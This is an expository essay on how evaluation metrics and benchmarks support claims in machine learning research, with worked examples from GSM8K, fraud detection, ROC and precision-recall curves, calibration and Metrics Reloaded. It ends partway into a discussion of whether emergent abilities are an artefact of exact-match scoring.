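# Whether one evaluation metric can support a broad claim in machine learning research

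## Metrics, benchmarks and the claims built on them

An evaluation metric is a rule that turns a system's outputs on a set of cases into a number. A benchmark is a set of tasks together with the metric for scoring them. In much of machine learning research, researchers test several systems on a benchmark, report the scores in a table, and conclude that the system with the best score is the best system. Often they also draw conclusions much broader than the results in the table. For example, they count how many questions a model answered correctly and conclude that the model can reason, or they find a lead of a few points on one test and conclude that one way of building systems is superior to another.

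Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, trace benchmarking to DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. DARPA had funded early work on artificial intelligence, but grand promises about translation and object recognition had gone largely unfulfilled. In the late 1980s it adopted what is now called the Common Task Framework. Researchers built systems for a narrow problem using public data, and evaluators scored those systems on held-back data. The framework was meant to move research away from broad claims about intelligence. Freiesleben and Zezulka find it ironic that researchers now make such claims again, based on benchmark scores.

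### From reasoning to a number

GSM8K is a convenient benchmark to follow from end to end because its problems are short and anyone can check the answers, though they are far too easy to separate the leading models of 2026. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced it as a collection of about 8,500 school maths problems written by people, each needing two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic. About 7,500 were for training and the rest for testing. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026) puts the test set at exactly 1,319 problems.

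*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, uses GSM8K to show how a benchmark comes to support a claim. GSM8K is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. This is a construct, a property that a claim is about but that researchers can't observe directly and must infer from something else. The task is answering school word problems, and the metric, exact match, turns the answers into a score. Researchers then use the score to support a claim about mathematical reasoning.

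Each link can fail. The link between the construct and the task weakens when the task also requires other abilities. A model needs reading comprehension to understand a math word problem and arithmetic to finish it, so a low score may reflect a weakness in either. Cobbe and colleagues recognized that arithmetic could affect scores and gave their models a calculator. Bean and colleagues would prefer that the benchmark itself account for these other abilities, because two laboratories will get different scores from equally capable models if only one provides a calculator.

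The next step, from task to metric, loses more information. In one GSM8K problem, which *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) reprints, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May, and the model must find the total, 72. Under exact match, a model gets the point if its final answer is 72 and no point otherwise. A model that wrote that Natalia sold 24 clips in April and 48 in May would get the point despite having both months wrong, while one that set up the problem correctly but made a mistake in the last addition and answered 62 would get nothing. Cobbe and colleagues acknowledge that some solutions in their data reached the right answer through flawed reasoning.

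A GSM8K score also depends on the procedure used to obtain it. Cobbe and colleagues trained a model of 6 billion parameters to write out its working before answering, and it scored 20.6%, compared with 5.2% when they trained it to give the answer straight away. The problems and the metric were the same both times, so a GSM8K score is hard to interpret without a description of the procedure.

### Counting right and wrong answers

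Exact match on GSM8K measures accuracy, the share of cases the system gets right. For many tasks, accuracy is not informative enough because it doesn't distinguish false positives from false negatives, and one may be more serious than the other.

The main proposal of Cobbe and colleagues supplies an example. They trained a second model, a verifier, to judge whether a proposed solution is correct. Imagine a verifier that must accept or reject 100 solutions, 20 of them correct (the numbers here are invented):

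| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution is correct | 15 true positives | 5 false negatives | 20 |
| Solution is wrong | 10 false positives | 70 true negatives | 80 |

"Positive" and "negative" refer to the verifier's verdict, "true" and "false" to whether the verdict was right. Three common metrics come out of the four cells:

- Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that were right: (15 + 70) / 100 = 0.85.
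- Precision is the share of accepted solutions that were correct: 15 / 25 = 0.60.
- Recall is the share of correct solutions that the verifier accepted: 15 / 20 = 0.75.

On a set of 100 solutions, 20 of them correct, a verifier with an accuracy of 0.85 is only slightly more accurate than one that rejects everything, which would score 0.80 with a recall of zero. A more cautious verifier that accepts only eight solutions, all of them correct, has an accuracy of 0.88 and a precision of 1.00, but it rejects twelve correct solutions, so its recall is 0.40. It has higher accuracy and precision than the first verifier but much lower recall. Which of the two is better depends on what the verifier is used for.

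### Comparing two orderings

A rank reversal occurs when two metrics order the same systems differently. Cobbe and colleagues found one on GSM8K. They trained a 6-billion-parameter model for 100 epochs, or passes through the training problems, and tracked both the share of test problems it solved with a single guess and the share it solved at least once in 100 guesses sampled with more variety. The single-guess score mostly kept rising throughout training. The hundred-guess score peaked within the first few epochs and then fell sharply, because the overtrained model kept producing the same few solutions. A late version of the model therefore ranks above an early one on the first metric and below it on the second. Since a verifier needs a varied set of solutions to choose from, Cobbe and colleagues trained the model for only two epochs when using it to supply those solutions.

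With more than two systems it helps to have a number for how far two orderings agree. Kendall's tau provides one by counting pairs. Suppose one metric orders four models A B C D, from best to worst, and another orders them B A D C. Four models make six pairs. Both metrics put A above C, A above D, B above C and B above D, so four pairs agree. They disagree about A and B, and about C and D. Tau is the difference between the two counts, divided by the number of pairs:

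$$\tau = \frac{\text{agreeing pairs} - \text{disagreeing pairs}}{\text{all pairs}} = \frac{4 - 2}{6} \approx 0.33$$

Tau is 1 for identical orderings, −1 for exactly opposite ones, and about 0 for unrelated ones. Tied scores need a small correction. Tau does not depend on where in the list the disagreement falls. It would be 0.67 if the second metric had swapped only C and D, and also if it had swapped only A and B, even though swapping A and B changes the winner. Spearman's rho, the other common rank correlation, is the ordinary correlation coefficient computed on the systems' ranks instead of their scores. It is 0.6 for the two orderings above.

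### Four kinds of claim

The claims that researchers draw from scores differ enormously in breadth. It is useful to separate four kinds, here with examples from GSM8K:

| Kind of claim | General form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Score claim | This system got this score | The 6-billion-parameter model scored 20.6% |
| Comparison claim | System A beats system B on this test | The model scores higher on GSM8K with a verifier than without one |
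| Domain claim | System A is better at this kind of work | The model with a verifier is better at school maths |
| General claim | This method or model has a general property | Verifiers make better use of extra training data than ordinary training does; the model can reason |

Researchers can easily move from a narrow claim to a broad one without noticing. The abstract by Cobbe and colleagues makes a comparison claim, that verification improves performance on GSM8K, and in the same sentence a general one, that it scales better with more data.

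A claim about a model's score is true as long as the scorer applied the rule correctly and the answer key is sound. Cobbe and colleagues estimate that fewer than 2% of their problems contain serious errors. That error rate matters little for a model that scores 20%, but it could account for the difference between two models that score 98% and 99%.

A comparison claim could be mere arithmetic, too: A got more of these 1,319 questions right than B did. Hardly anyone cares about those particular questions, though. What people want to know is whether A would also win on a fresh set of the same sort. Freiesleben and Zezulka set out the gap in symbols. The benchmark yields an average error over the *n* test cases,

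$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

where *f*(*x*) is the model's answer to question *x*, *y* is the right answer, and the metric ℓ gives 1 for a miss and 0 for a match. The quantity of interest is the average over all the questions that the same source could have produced. The one is a good estimate of the other if the test questions had no influence on the model, if they are independent draws from a single source, and if there are enough of them.

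The number of test questions needed depends on the size of the lead. If a model gets 80% of 1,319 questions right, the standard error of its score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,319), or about 1.1 percentage points, so the score is uncertain by roughly two points either way. A half-point lead over another model is weak evidence unless the two models were right and wrong on nearly the same questions. Rankings can also be unstable outside language modelling. In a sociology contest that Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss, entrants submitted 160 models to predict how teenagers' lives would turn out. When the organisers redrew the test cases at random from the same data, the winner for school grades changed more than half the time.

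The requirement that test questions have no influence on the model is harder to meet with a public benchmark, since the questions may turn up in the training data. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) tested for this with GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems that human annotators wrote to match GSM8K in difficulty. Some models did worse on the new set, by as much as 8 points according to *Excess Separability* (2026). The drop could come from memorisation, which is the obvious explanation, or, as *Excess Separability* points out, from the new problems being harder in some way that nobody had thought to match. But the 2024 paper also found that models more likely to reproduce GSM8K problems tended to show larger drops (a Spearman correlation of about 0.6). Harder problems alone would not easily explain that, so memorisation probably accounts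 for part of the gap. Even the worst-affected models could still solve new problems, so their inflated scores did reflect some real ability. Inflated scores most undermine a claim that one model is better than another when only one of the two has seen the questions.

For a domain claim, the lead must also hold on other tests of the same kind of work and under other reasonable metrics. The best-studied case is ImageNet, a benchmark in which systems assign photographs to 1,000 categories, and the evidence there is fairly encouraging. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that when researchers rebuilt the test set by the original recipe, models did 11% to 14% worse on the new images, but their ranking stayed the same. A separate study of 16 models found that the ImageNet ranking carried over almost perfectly to other image-classification tasks. Changing the metric had a little more effect. When experts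 listed every acceptable label for each picture instead of a single one, the ranking held up well but the gaps between models shrank, which weakened the support for saying that one model is much better than another, rather than just better. ImageNet is only one benchmark in one field, and rankings elsewhere may be less stable.

One kind of general claim is about a method, and it covers models and data that nobody has tried yet. Cobbe and colleagues tested verification on one benchmark with two sizes of one model family, and even there it did not help when training data was scarce. Experiments in more settings would strengthen or refute a general claim that verification helps.

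A claim that a model can reason poses a different difficulty, because people do not agree on which set of tests would settle it. Psychologists faced the same problem with traits such as anxiety. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, imagine a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat on hearing that they have failed an exam. Anyone who wants only to predict sweaty palms can stop there. Anyone who says that the test measures proneness to anxiety has to deal with rivals: perhaps it measures academic ambition, and ambitious students take failure badly. The way to find out is to collect more evidence. Do the scores go with other signs of anxiety, such as friends' ratings of tenseness? Are they unrelated to things that ambition would affect, such as career aims? (Psychologists call these convergent and discriminant validity.)

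Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence about the construct it is said to measure. It depends on how the score is interpreted, so the same score can have high validity for one claim and low validity for another. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) consider a system that does well on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. That result is reasonable evidence that the system can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, which is easy to test directly. It is much weaker evidence of expert-level mathematical reasoning, and researchers need more evidence the further their claim goes beyond what they measured. Salaudeen and colleagues also argue against discarding a benchmark just because it falls short of measuring reasoning. If olympiad scores reliably predict textbook scores, they are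 useful for that purpose whatever they measure.

Bean and colleagues similarly judge GSM8K a generally valid measure of performance on school maths questions, but want a clearer argument from anyone who uses the result to make claims about logical reasoning. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a brief for policymakers, reduces the check to asking what someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match. In its example, high accuracy at arithmetic is a good reason to use a model as a calculator but weak evidence that it is intelligent.

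All of these checks apply to a paper that reports a single metric. The metric is only one possible weakness in the paper's argument, but researchers can choose it, and the two verifiers and the overtrained model show that a different choice can produce a different winner. Which of the four kinds of claim can one metric support, and under what conditions?

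## When one metric is enough, and how to choose it

One metric is enough for a claim about a system's score on that metric. A claim that compares systems may need more, yet the usual advice to people who build products is to pick one. In *Machine Learning Yearning*, Ng (2018) tells teams to agree on a single-number metric early, within a week for a new project.

Ng's example is an app that finds pictures of cats. One classifier has a precision of 95% and a recall of 90%, and another has 98% and 85%, so it isn't clear which to keep. If the team combines precision and recall into an F1 score, the first classifier scores 92.4% and the second 91.0%, and the team can keep the first and continue working. Teams try dozens of ideas, and much of their progress comes in steps of about 0.1 percentage points, which are too small to notice by trying out the app for a few hours.

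Researchers have two further reasons to settle on one metric when they publish. First, a shared metric lets readers compare papers. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues, 2023) reports 97 different metrics from about 15 years of competitions in biomedical image analysis. With that much choice, two papers on the same problem may have no metric in common. Second, researchers who name their metric in advance can't try ten and report only the one that makes their system look best.

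Most systems have to meet several requirements at once. Ng's solution is to optimise one metric and turn the others into limits. Suppose three classifiers have these results:

| Classifier | Accuracy | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 80 ms |
| B | 92% | 95 ms |
| C | 95% | 1,500 ms |

If anything up to 100 milliseconds is fast enough, B wins because it is the most accurate classifier within the limit. Ng prefers this to a formula such as accuracy minus half the running time, which has no natural meaning. But the winner depends on the limit. A would win with a limit of 90 milliseconds, and C would win with a limit of two seconds. The team therefore needs to base the limit on something other than the results, such as how long users will wait.

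Ng also tells teams to replace a metric that picks the wrong system. If the more accurate cat classifier sometimes lets pornographic images through, the team should add a heavy penalty for those images to the metric. This is sensible for a team whose only aim is a better app, but in a paper that compares methods, it would let researchers choose the metric after seeing the results.

A single metric certainly makes decisions faster. Whether it makes them correctly depends on what the errors cost.

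### Two classifiers that split the metrics

Consider an invented example. A bank has 1,000 transactions, of which 50 are fraudulent, and two classifiers that flag suspicious ones.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds flagged (true positives) | 40 | 20 |
| Honest transactions flagged (false positives) | 60 | 10 |
| Frauds missed (false negatives) | 10 | 30 |
| Honest transactions passed (true negatives) | 890 | 940 |
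| Accuracy | 93.0% | **96.0%** |
| Precision | 0.40 | **0.67** |
| Recall | **0.80** | 0.40 |
| F1 | **0.53** | 0.50 |
| Matthews correlation | **0.54** | 0.50 |

Like the verifier that rejects everything, a program that always answers "honest" has high accuracy. It scores 95.0%, which beats A. The problem gets worse as the positive class gets rarer. Provost and Fawcett point out in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* that when negatives outnumber positives by 999 to 1, always predicting the negative class scores 99.9%.

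F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

The harmonic mean of precision and recall stays close to the smaller of the two, so a classifier with excellent precision and very low recall can't have a high F1. The formula doesn't include true negatives, so neither classifier's F1 would change if the bank added a million legitimate transactions that both passed correctly.

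The Matthews correlation coefficient is the correlation between the verdicts and the truth. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{\text{flagged} \times \text{fraudulent} \times \text{honest} \times \text{passed}}}$$

The four terms under the root are transaction totals. Of the 1,000 transactions, classifier A flags 100 and passes 900, and 50 are fraudulent and 950 honest, so its coefficient is (40 × 890 − 60 × 10) / √(100 × 50 × 950 × 900), or 0.54. Liu, Cabrera Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models*, note that the coefficient uses all four cells of the table, which is why many people prefer it to accuracy when one class is rare.

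Accuracy and precision rank B first, while recall, F1 and the Matthews correlation rank A first. Counting how many metrics favor each one would be a poor way to choose, because the metrics are not independent. F1, for example, is calculated from precision and recall. None of the five formulas includes what a missed fraud costs the bank.

### When the costs are known

Provost and Fawcett give the formula that does have such a place. Write TPR for the share of positives that the classifier flags (the same thing as recall) and FPR for the share of negatives that it flags. The expected cost per case is

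$$p(\text{pos}) \cdot (1 - \text{TPR}) \cdot c_{\text{miss}} \;+\; p(\text{neg}) \cdot \text{FPR} \cdot c_{\text{alarm}}$$

where *p*(pos) is the base rate, the share of all cases that are positive, and the two *c* terms are the costs of a miss and of a false alarm. The bank's numbers give

- classifier A: 0.01 × *c*(miss) + 0.06 × *c*(alarm)
- classifier B: 0.03 × *c*(miss) + 0.01 × *c*(alarm)

A is cheaper when 0.05 × *c*(alarm) is less than 0.02 × *c*(miss), that is, when a miss costs more than 2.5 times as much as a false alarm. With false alarms costing £10 each in staff time and missed frauds averaging £200, errors on the 1,000 transactions cost £2,600 with A and £6,100 with B. If missed frauds average £15 instead, the errors cost £750 with A and £550 with B.

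Accuracy is the special case in which both errors are equally bad, a ratio of 1, and at that ratio B is better. Anyone who ranks fraud detectors by accuracy has assumed this ratio, probably without meaning to. Provost and Fawcett find it hard to imagine a field where the two errors are equally bad, and they give mushroom classification as an example where they are not.

The bank doesn't need to know its costs exactly. It needs to know which side of 2.5 it is on. Adding two do-nothing policies to the comparison gives the full range:

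| Cost of a miss, relative to a false alarm | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Flag nothing |
| 0.5 to 2.5 | Classifier B |
| 2.5 to 89 | Classifier A |
| Above 89 | Flag everything |

A bank that puts the ratio between 10 and 50 needs only one metric, expected cost, to support its claim that A performs best.

The answer depends on the base rate. Suppose fraud makes up 1% of transactions instead of 5%, and each classifier still flags the same share of frauds and the same share of honest transactions. Each fraud caught then comes with far more false alarms, so a miss has to cost about 13 times as much as a false alarm before A is the better choice. Researchers often build test sets with a convenient share of positives, so the classifier that does best on the test set may not do best in ordinary use. The formula also gives every miss the same cost, although missing a £20,000 fraud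 is much worse than missing a £20 one, and in medicine people may not agree on any ratio.

### When one curve is nowhere lower

Sometimes nobody needs to agree on a ratio. Most classifiers give each case a score, such as an estimated probability of fraud, and the bank acts on cases that score above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more frauds but also flags more honest customers. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve shows this trade-off by plotting the true positive rate (TPR) on the vertical axis against the false positive rate (FPR) on the horizontal axis, with one point for every threshold. The curve runs from the bottom left, where the classifier flags nothing, to the top right, where it flags everything.

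Suppose the ROC curve of system S is nowhere lower than that of system T. For any threshold on T, S can then match T's false-positive rate with a true-positive rate at least as high. At those settings, the false-alarm term in the cost formula is the same for both systems, and the miss term is no larger for S. This includes T's best threshold, so S at its best threshold has a cost no higher than T at its best, whatever the costs of each error and however rare the positives.

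S also does at least as well as T on the other common metrics. At any recall, S raises no more false alarms than T, so its precision and best achievable F1 are at least as high. The area under its curve is at least as large. A paper could therefore report almost any one of these metrics and reach the same ranking.

That result depends on several assumptions. Each system must run at a well-chosen threshold, since a better system with a badly chosen threshold can easily perform worse. The base rate of fraud may change, but the kinds of fraudulent and honest transactions must stay the same, or the curves will shift. Researchers also have only an estimate of each curve. With 50 frauds in the test set, each one changes the measured detection rate by two percentage points, so two curves that run close together may well cross on the next sample.

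The choice is harder when the curves cross. Provost and Fawcett draw the convex hull of all the curves, which is roughly the shape of a string pulled tight over the top of them. A system that lies entirely below the hull is not the best choice under any combination of costs and base rates. This can be true even if no single rival beats it everywhere, because different rivals can beat it in different places. Researchers can discard such systems without knowing any costs. To choose among the rest, they need at least a rough idea of the costs, or a fixed limit on false alarms. Ng gives the example of a smart speaker that should miss its wake-up word as rarely as possible, with at most one false awakening every 24 hours. Provost and Fawcett call this kind of rule the Neyman–Pearson criterion, and plot three classifiers that each perform best under a different limit.

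The bank's two classifiers are single points in such a plot, A at an FPR of 6.3% and a TPR of 80%, B at 1.1% and 40%. Both points could lie on the same curve, because A and B could be one model with two different thresholds. Their different rankings on the five metrics would then reflect only the choice of threshold. Papers that compare models at a default threshold of 0.5 constantly risk reporting two points on the same curve as a difference in model quality.

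### Areas under curves

When the curves cross and researchers don't know the costs, they often report the area under a curve, which summarises all thresholds in one number. AUROC, the area under the ROC curve, equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. AUPRC is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall, and guessing gives roughly the base rate, or 0.05 for the bank. Researchers usually estimate AUPRC with average precision, which ranks cases from highest score to lowest and takes the mean of the precision at each positive case.

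A common belief holds that AUPRC is the better metric when positives are rare. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, show that this is wrong as a general rule. They first write both areas in the same form:

$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}_t\big[\text{FPR}(t)\big]$$

$$\text{AUPRC} = 1 - p(\text{neg}) \cdot \mathbb{E}_t\left[\frac{\text{FPR}(t)}{P(\text{score} > t)}\right]$$

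In both formulas, the threshold *t* takes the score of each positive case in turn, and 𝔼 is the average over those thresholds. AUROC uses the plain average of the false-positive rates. AUPRC first divides each rate by the share of all cases that score above the threshold. At high thresholds that share is tiny, so dividing by it makes false positives there count for much more.

Eight transactions are enough to show the effect. Ranked from most to least suspicious, they are honest, fraud, honest, fraud, and then four honest ones. This ranking contains two mistakes of the kind McDermott and colleagues analyse, where a positive (fraud) is directly below a negative (honest). Swapping the two transactions in a pair corrects that mistake.

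| | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Original order | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Upper pair corrected | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Lower pair corrected | 0.83 | 0.58 |

Both corrections raise AUROC by the same amount, but the upper one raises average precision three times as much as the lower one. McDermott and colleagues prove that every such correction raises AUROC equally, and raises AUPRC more the higher up it occurs. The choice between the two metrics therefore depends on whether errors at the top of the list matter most, not on how rare positives are.

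The intended use of a model sometimes determines which metric to choose. A laboratory that can afford to test only the 20 most promising molecules gains nothing from improvements further down the ranking, and McDermott and colleagues recommend AUPRC for this case. They recommend AUROC when nobody knows yet how people will use the model, and also when misses are very harmful, as in early cancer screening, where the main concern is patients who have cancer but receive low scores. By their own reasoning, though, a metric for screening should give extra weight to mistakes at low scores, and AUROC weights all mistakes equally. AUROC is still better than AUPRC for screening, but expected cost at the threshold the clinic will use would be better than either.

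When positives are much more common in one group of people than in another, members of the first group tend to fill the top of the list, where AUPRC gives the most weight. McDermott and colleagues also prove that as positives in the second group become vanishingly rare, the correction that raises AUPRC most will almost certainly lie entirely within the first group. The proof assumes that the model's scores are perfectly calibrated (a term explained below) for the second group, and it describes a limit that no real dataset reaches.

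In simulations with 5% positives in one group and 1% in the other, McDermott and colleagues improved a model step by step, each time keeping the change that most raised the chosen metric. Under AUROC, both groups gained about equally. Under AUPRC, the 5% group gained far more, and in the more realistic of the two main set-ups the model got worse at ranking the 1% group. That set-up had only 100 cases per group, so the 1% group had about one positive, and the measured size of the effect is unreliable even after averaging over 20 simulated datasets. On four real datasets, split by sex and by race, the results were mixed where the two groups had similar rates of positives and went in the predicted direction where the rates differed more. The tendency grew with the difference (a Spearman correlation of 0.905 over the eight splits). The proof about weighting is solid and the harm to groups is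 a real risk, but these experiments don't establish how large that harm usually is.

McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers, partly with a language model, and found 424 that state this belief. Of these, 167 cite nothing for it, and 135 of the remaining 257 cite only papers that do not make the claim. The most common citation, used 144 times, argues that the precision–recall curve can be more informative than the ROC curve when positives are rare. That is different from claiming that models should be ranked by the area under the precision–recall curve.

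Liu and colleagues repeat that argument about curves in 2026, and the bank example shows why it appeals. Classifier A flags 6.3% of honest transactions, which looks harmless on a ROC curve. But those 60 false alarms make up 60% of all its alarms, so its precision is 0.40. A person deciding whether A is good enough to use should look at precision. But a metric used to rank models only has to put them in the right order, even if its values look flattering.

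Liu and colleagues cite the statistician David Hand's objection that AUROC rests on hidden and possibly inconsistent assumptions about how serious each kind of error is. AUROC also averages over thresholds that nobody would use. A hospital that must catch 95% of cases can instead compare models by their false-positive rates at a recall of 0.95.

### Whether the scores mean what they seem to mean

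AUROC and AUPRC depend only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would leave both areas unchanged. A transaction with a 16% chance of being fraudulent would then have a score of 8%, which matters to anyone who acts on the number. By Provost and Fawcett's cost rule, a bank should flag a transaction when its probability of fraud exceeds *c*(alarm) / (*c*(alarm) + *c*(miss)). If a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm, the cutoff is 10%, and a bank relying on the 8% score would wrongly let the transaction through.

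A classifier is calibrated when its scores match observed frequencies, so that 80% of the cases it scores at 0.8 turn out to be positive. A calibrated classifier can still be unhelpful. If a program gave each of the bank's 1,000 transactions a score of 0.05, it would be perfectly calibrated, since 5% of them are fraudulent, but it couldn't tell any two of them apart. *Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022) also warns against reading a calibrated score as an individual patient's risk. When a calibrated model gives a patient 0.8, 80% of the patients with that score have the disease, but another model that is just as well calibrated might give the same patient 0.3.

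The most familiar measure is the expected calibration error. It sorts cases into bins by score and averages the gap between the mean score and the actual share of positives in each bin. Reinke and colleagues caution that on a small test set the error comes out well above zero even for a perfectly calibrated model. This happens because a bin of ten cases with scores of 0.8 will often contain seven or nine positives instead of eight.

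The Brier score doesn't use bins. It is the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the actual outcomes, summed over the classes and averaged over the cases, so lower is better. It measures both calibration and the ability to tell cases apart, which makes it attractive as a single metric for systems that output probabilities. When positives are rare, however, a useless system can get a score that looks excellent. The program that gives every transaction a probability of 0.05 scores 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 2.

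### One name, two formulas

Even researchers who agree on a metric may not be computing the same thing. Macro F1 is a common choice for tasks with several classes because it gives a rare class as much weight as a frequent one. But some people compute F1 for each class and average the results, while others average precision and recall over the classes first and then compute one F1 from the two averages. Treating "fraud" and "honest" as the two classes, the bank's classifiers get

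| | Average of the class F1 scores | F1 of the averages |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 0.748 | 0.772 |
| Classifier B | 0.740 | 0.751 |

A scores higher than B in both columns. But if one paper reports A's score using the left-hand formula and another reports B's using the right-hand formula, B appears to be better, 0.751 to 0.748.

With more lopsided systems, the two formulas can reverse a ranking. On a test set of 100 positive and 10 negative cases, a system that flags 10 of the positives and nothing else scores 0.18 by the left-hand formula and 0.55 by the right-hand one. Flipping a coin for every case scores about 0.40 and 0.50. The coin is therefore much better than the system by one version of "macro F1" and slightly worse by the other.

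Reinke and colleagues found the same problem with "mean average precision", a standard metric for detecting objects in images. A well-known 2018 competition on finding cells used that name for a new metric, in which even "precision" had a different formula, and influential later papers copied it. One metric can also have two names. Three of 138 biomedical competitions ranked entrants by two metrics that the organisers thought were different but were versions of the same one. Printing the formula or releasing the code would prevent all of this with almost no effort.

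### Choosing by the problem

People often choose a metric out of habit, which is a poor guide. Reinke and colleagues examined the designs of those 138 competitions, held between 2018 and 2022, and found that the organisers of 24% of them chose their metrics because they were common in the community. They also catalogue 37 sources of error in three groups: treating the problem as the wrong kind of task, picking a metric that doesn't suit it, and applying a suitable metric badly.

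The companion project, *Metrics Reloaded*, turns the catalogue into a procedure. The user first fills in a "problem fingerprint", a list of yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions about the problem. The choice of metric does not depend on the user's algorithm, and Maier-Hein and colleagues reject the habit of testing a system with the loss function used to train it.

The fingerprint begins with the type of task. A program may have to label a whole image, find objects in it, mark every pixel that belongs to some structure, or outline each object separately. Confusing these tasks can lead to a metric that favours the wrong prediction. Reinke and colleagues show an image with three structures of very different sizes. One prediction finds all three and another finds only one. The second gets the higher Dice score, which is F1 computed over pixels, even though a doctor counting tumours would want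 the first.

The remaining questions concern the purpose of the work, the structures in the image, the data and the program's output. Is a miss worse than a false alarm? Are the structures tiny or tubular? Is one class rare, and is it as rare in the test set as in real use? How reliable are the human annotations? Does the program output scores or only class labels? Two projects might train identical networks and still need different metrics. For example, planning radiotherapy requires exact outlines, whereas tracking cells may require only the locations of their centres.

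The user's answers determine the path through a decision tree that adds metrics one at a time. For labelling whole images, the tree can add up to four types of metric: one that covers all classes together, one for each class at a fixed threshold, one that covers all thresholds, and one for calibration.

In the project's example of classifying mammograms as cancer or no cancer, the tree adds no metric for all classes together. For verdicts at a fixed threshold it gives net benefit, which is the number of cancers found minus the false alarms, converted to the same unit. The conversion rate depends on the risk at which the doctor would act. A doctor who would act on a 10% risk of cancer accepts nine false alarms for each cancer found, so each false alarm counts as a ninth of a cancer. If the bank's 1,000 cases were mammograms, A's net benefit would be 40 − 60/9, or about 33 cancers per 1,000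 women, and B's would be 19. The two break even at 2.5 false alarms per cancer, the same ratio as before, because net benefit is expected cost in another form. The tree gives average precision for performance across thresholds and the Brier score for comparing the calibration of several systems.

Choosing average precision goes against the advice of McDermott and colleagues, who prefer AUROC for early cancer screening. Maier-Hein and colleagues also make AUROC their default, but allow average precision because it reflects the share of flagged cases that are real. If the mammograms come from screening, McDermott and colleagues have the better argument, since they prove which corrections improve each metric most, and the missed cancers are not among the highest-scored cases. The problem is limited because net benefit directly accounts for the relative harm of misses and false alarms.

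A well-chosen metric can still give a misleading result if it is applied badly. If one patient contributed 50 images and four others contributed one each, a plain average over images mostly describes the first patient. Maier-Hein and colleagues recommend averaging within each patient or hospital first, and reporting confidence intervals for every metric.

Ng recommends a single number, while *Metrics Reloaded* usually produces several, on the grounds that one metric rarely covers everything a biomedical problem requires. The two approaches are compatible because they suit different decisions. A team choosing among fifty versions of a model needs to rank them, which calls for one number. A hospital deciding whether to trust the final version needs to know about its misses, false alarms and probabilities, and can consider several metrics. Even the hospital could name net benefit as the primary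 metric, the one that decides the main claim, if its doctors agree on a conversion rate between misses and false alarms.

The procedure comes from a Delphi process, in which experts answer repeated rounds of surveys and see one another's objections until they converge. The consortium had 73 experts and held five workshops and nine surveys between 2020 and 2022. Each part of the decision tree needed more than 75% agreement, and median agreement was 93%. The process was good at gathering knowledge that no one field had. For instance, expected cost, which was already well known in speech recognition but hardly known in medical imaging, entered the recommendations after people from outside the consortium commented on social media.

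Agreement does not show that the recommended metrics pick better systems. Maier-Hein and colleagues acknowledge that there is no list of correct answers to check the framework against. They tested it on a range of biomedical problems, which shows that it gives usable answers but not that those answers are right. Stronger evidence would come from an experiment in which some teams select systems with the framework, others use their usual metrics, and researchers compare how the chosen systems perform in clinics. Until someone runs it, the case for the recommendations rests on the reasons given for them, which vary in strength. Some are mathematical, such as accuracy's dependence on the base rate. Others are closer to professional judgement, which can be widely shared and still wrong, as happened with the belief about AUPRC that hundreds of papers supported.

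## How a scoring rule can create or hide a sudden jump

The choice of metric can affect the shape of a trend as well as the order of a ranking. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of tasks on which every small language model failed and the largest ones did well, with little in between. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller ones could not have predicted it. Their general claim about what happens as models grow rested mostly on graphs of exact match and multiple-choice accuracy.

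The clearest example is three-digit addition, on which a model with 6 billion parameters scored 1%, one with 13 billion scored 8%, and one with 175 billion scored 80% (recounted in Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025, *Large Language Models and Emergence*). Wei and colleagues found the same pattern on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Models of up to about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while models of 70 to 280 billion did much better. The claim that abilities arrive without warning attracted so much attention partly because it implies that dangerous abilities might too.

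In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the models had improved steadily and that all-or-nothing metrics had made this improvement look like a jump.

### How steady improvement turns into a jump

A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a digit or part of a word. Suppose the right answer has *L* tokens, and the model gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others. Exact match gives a point only when all of them are right, so the chance of a point is

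$$P(\text{exact match}) = \underbrace{p \times p \times \cdots \times p}_{L \text{ times}} = p^{L}$$

The expected number of wrong tokens is *L*(1 − *p*), which falls in a straight line as *p* rises. For an answer of ten tokens, the two metrics compare as follows:

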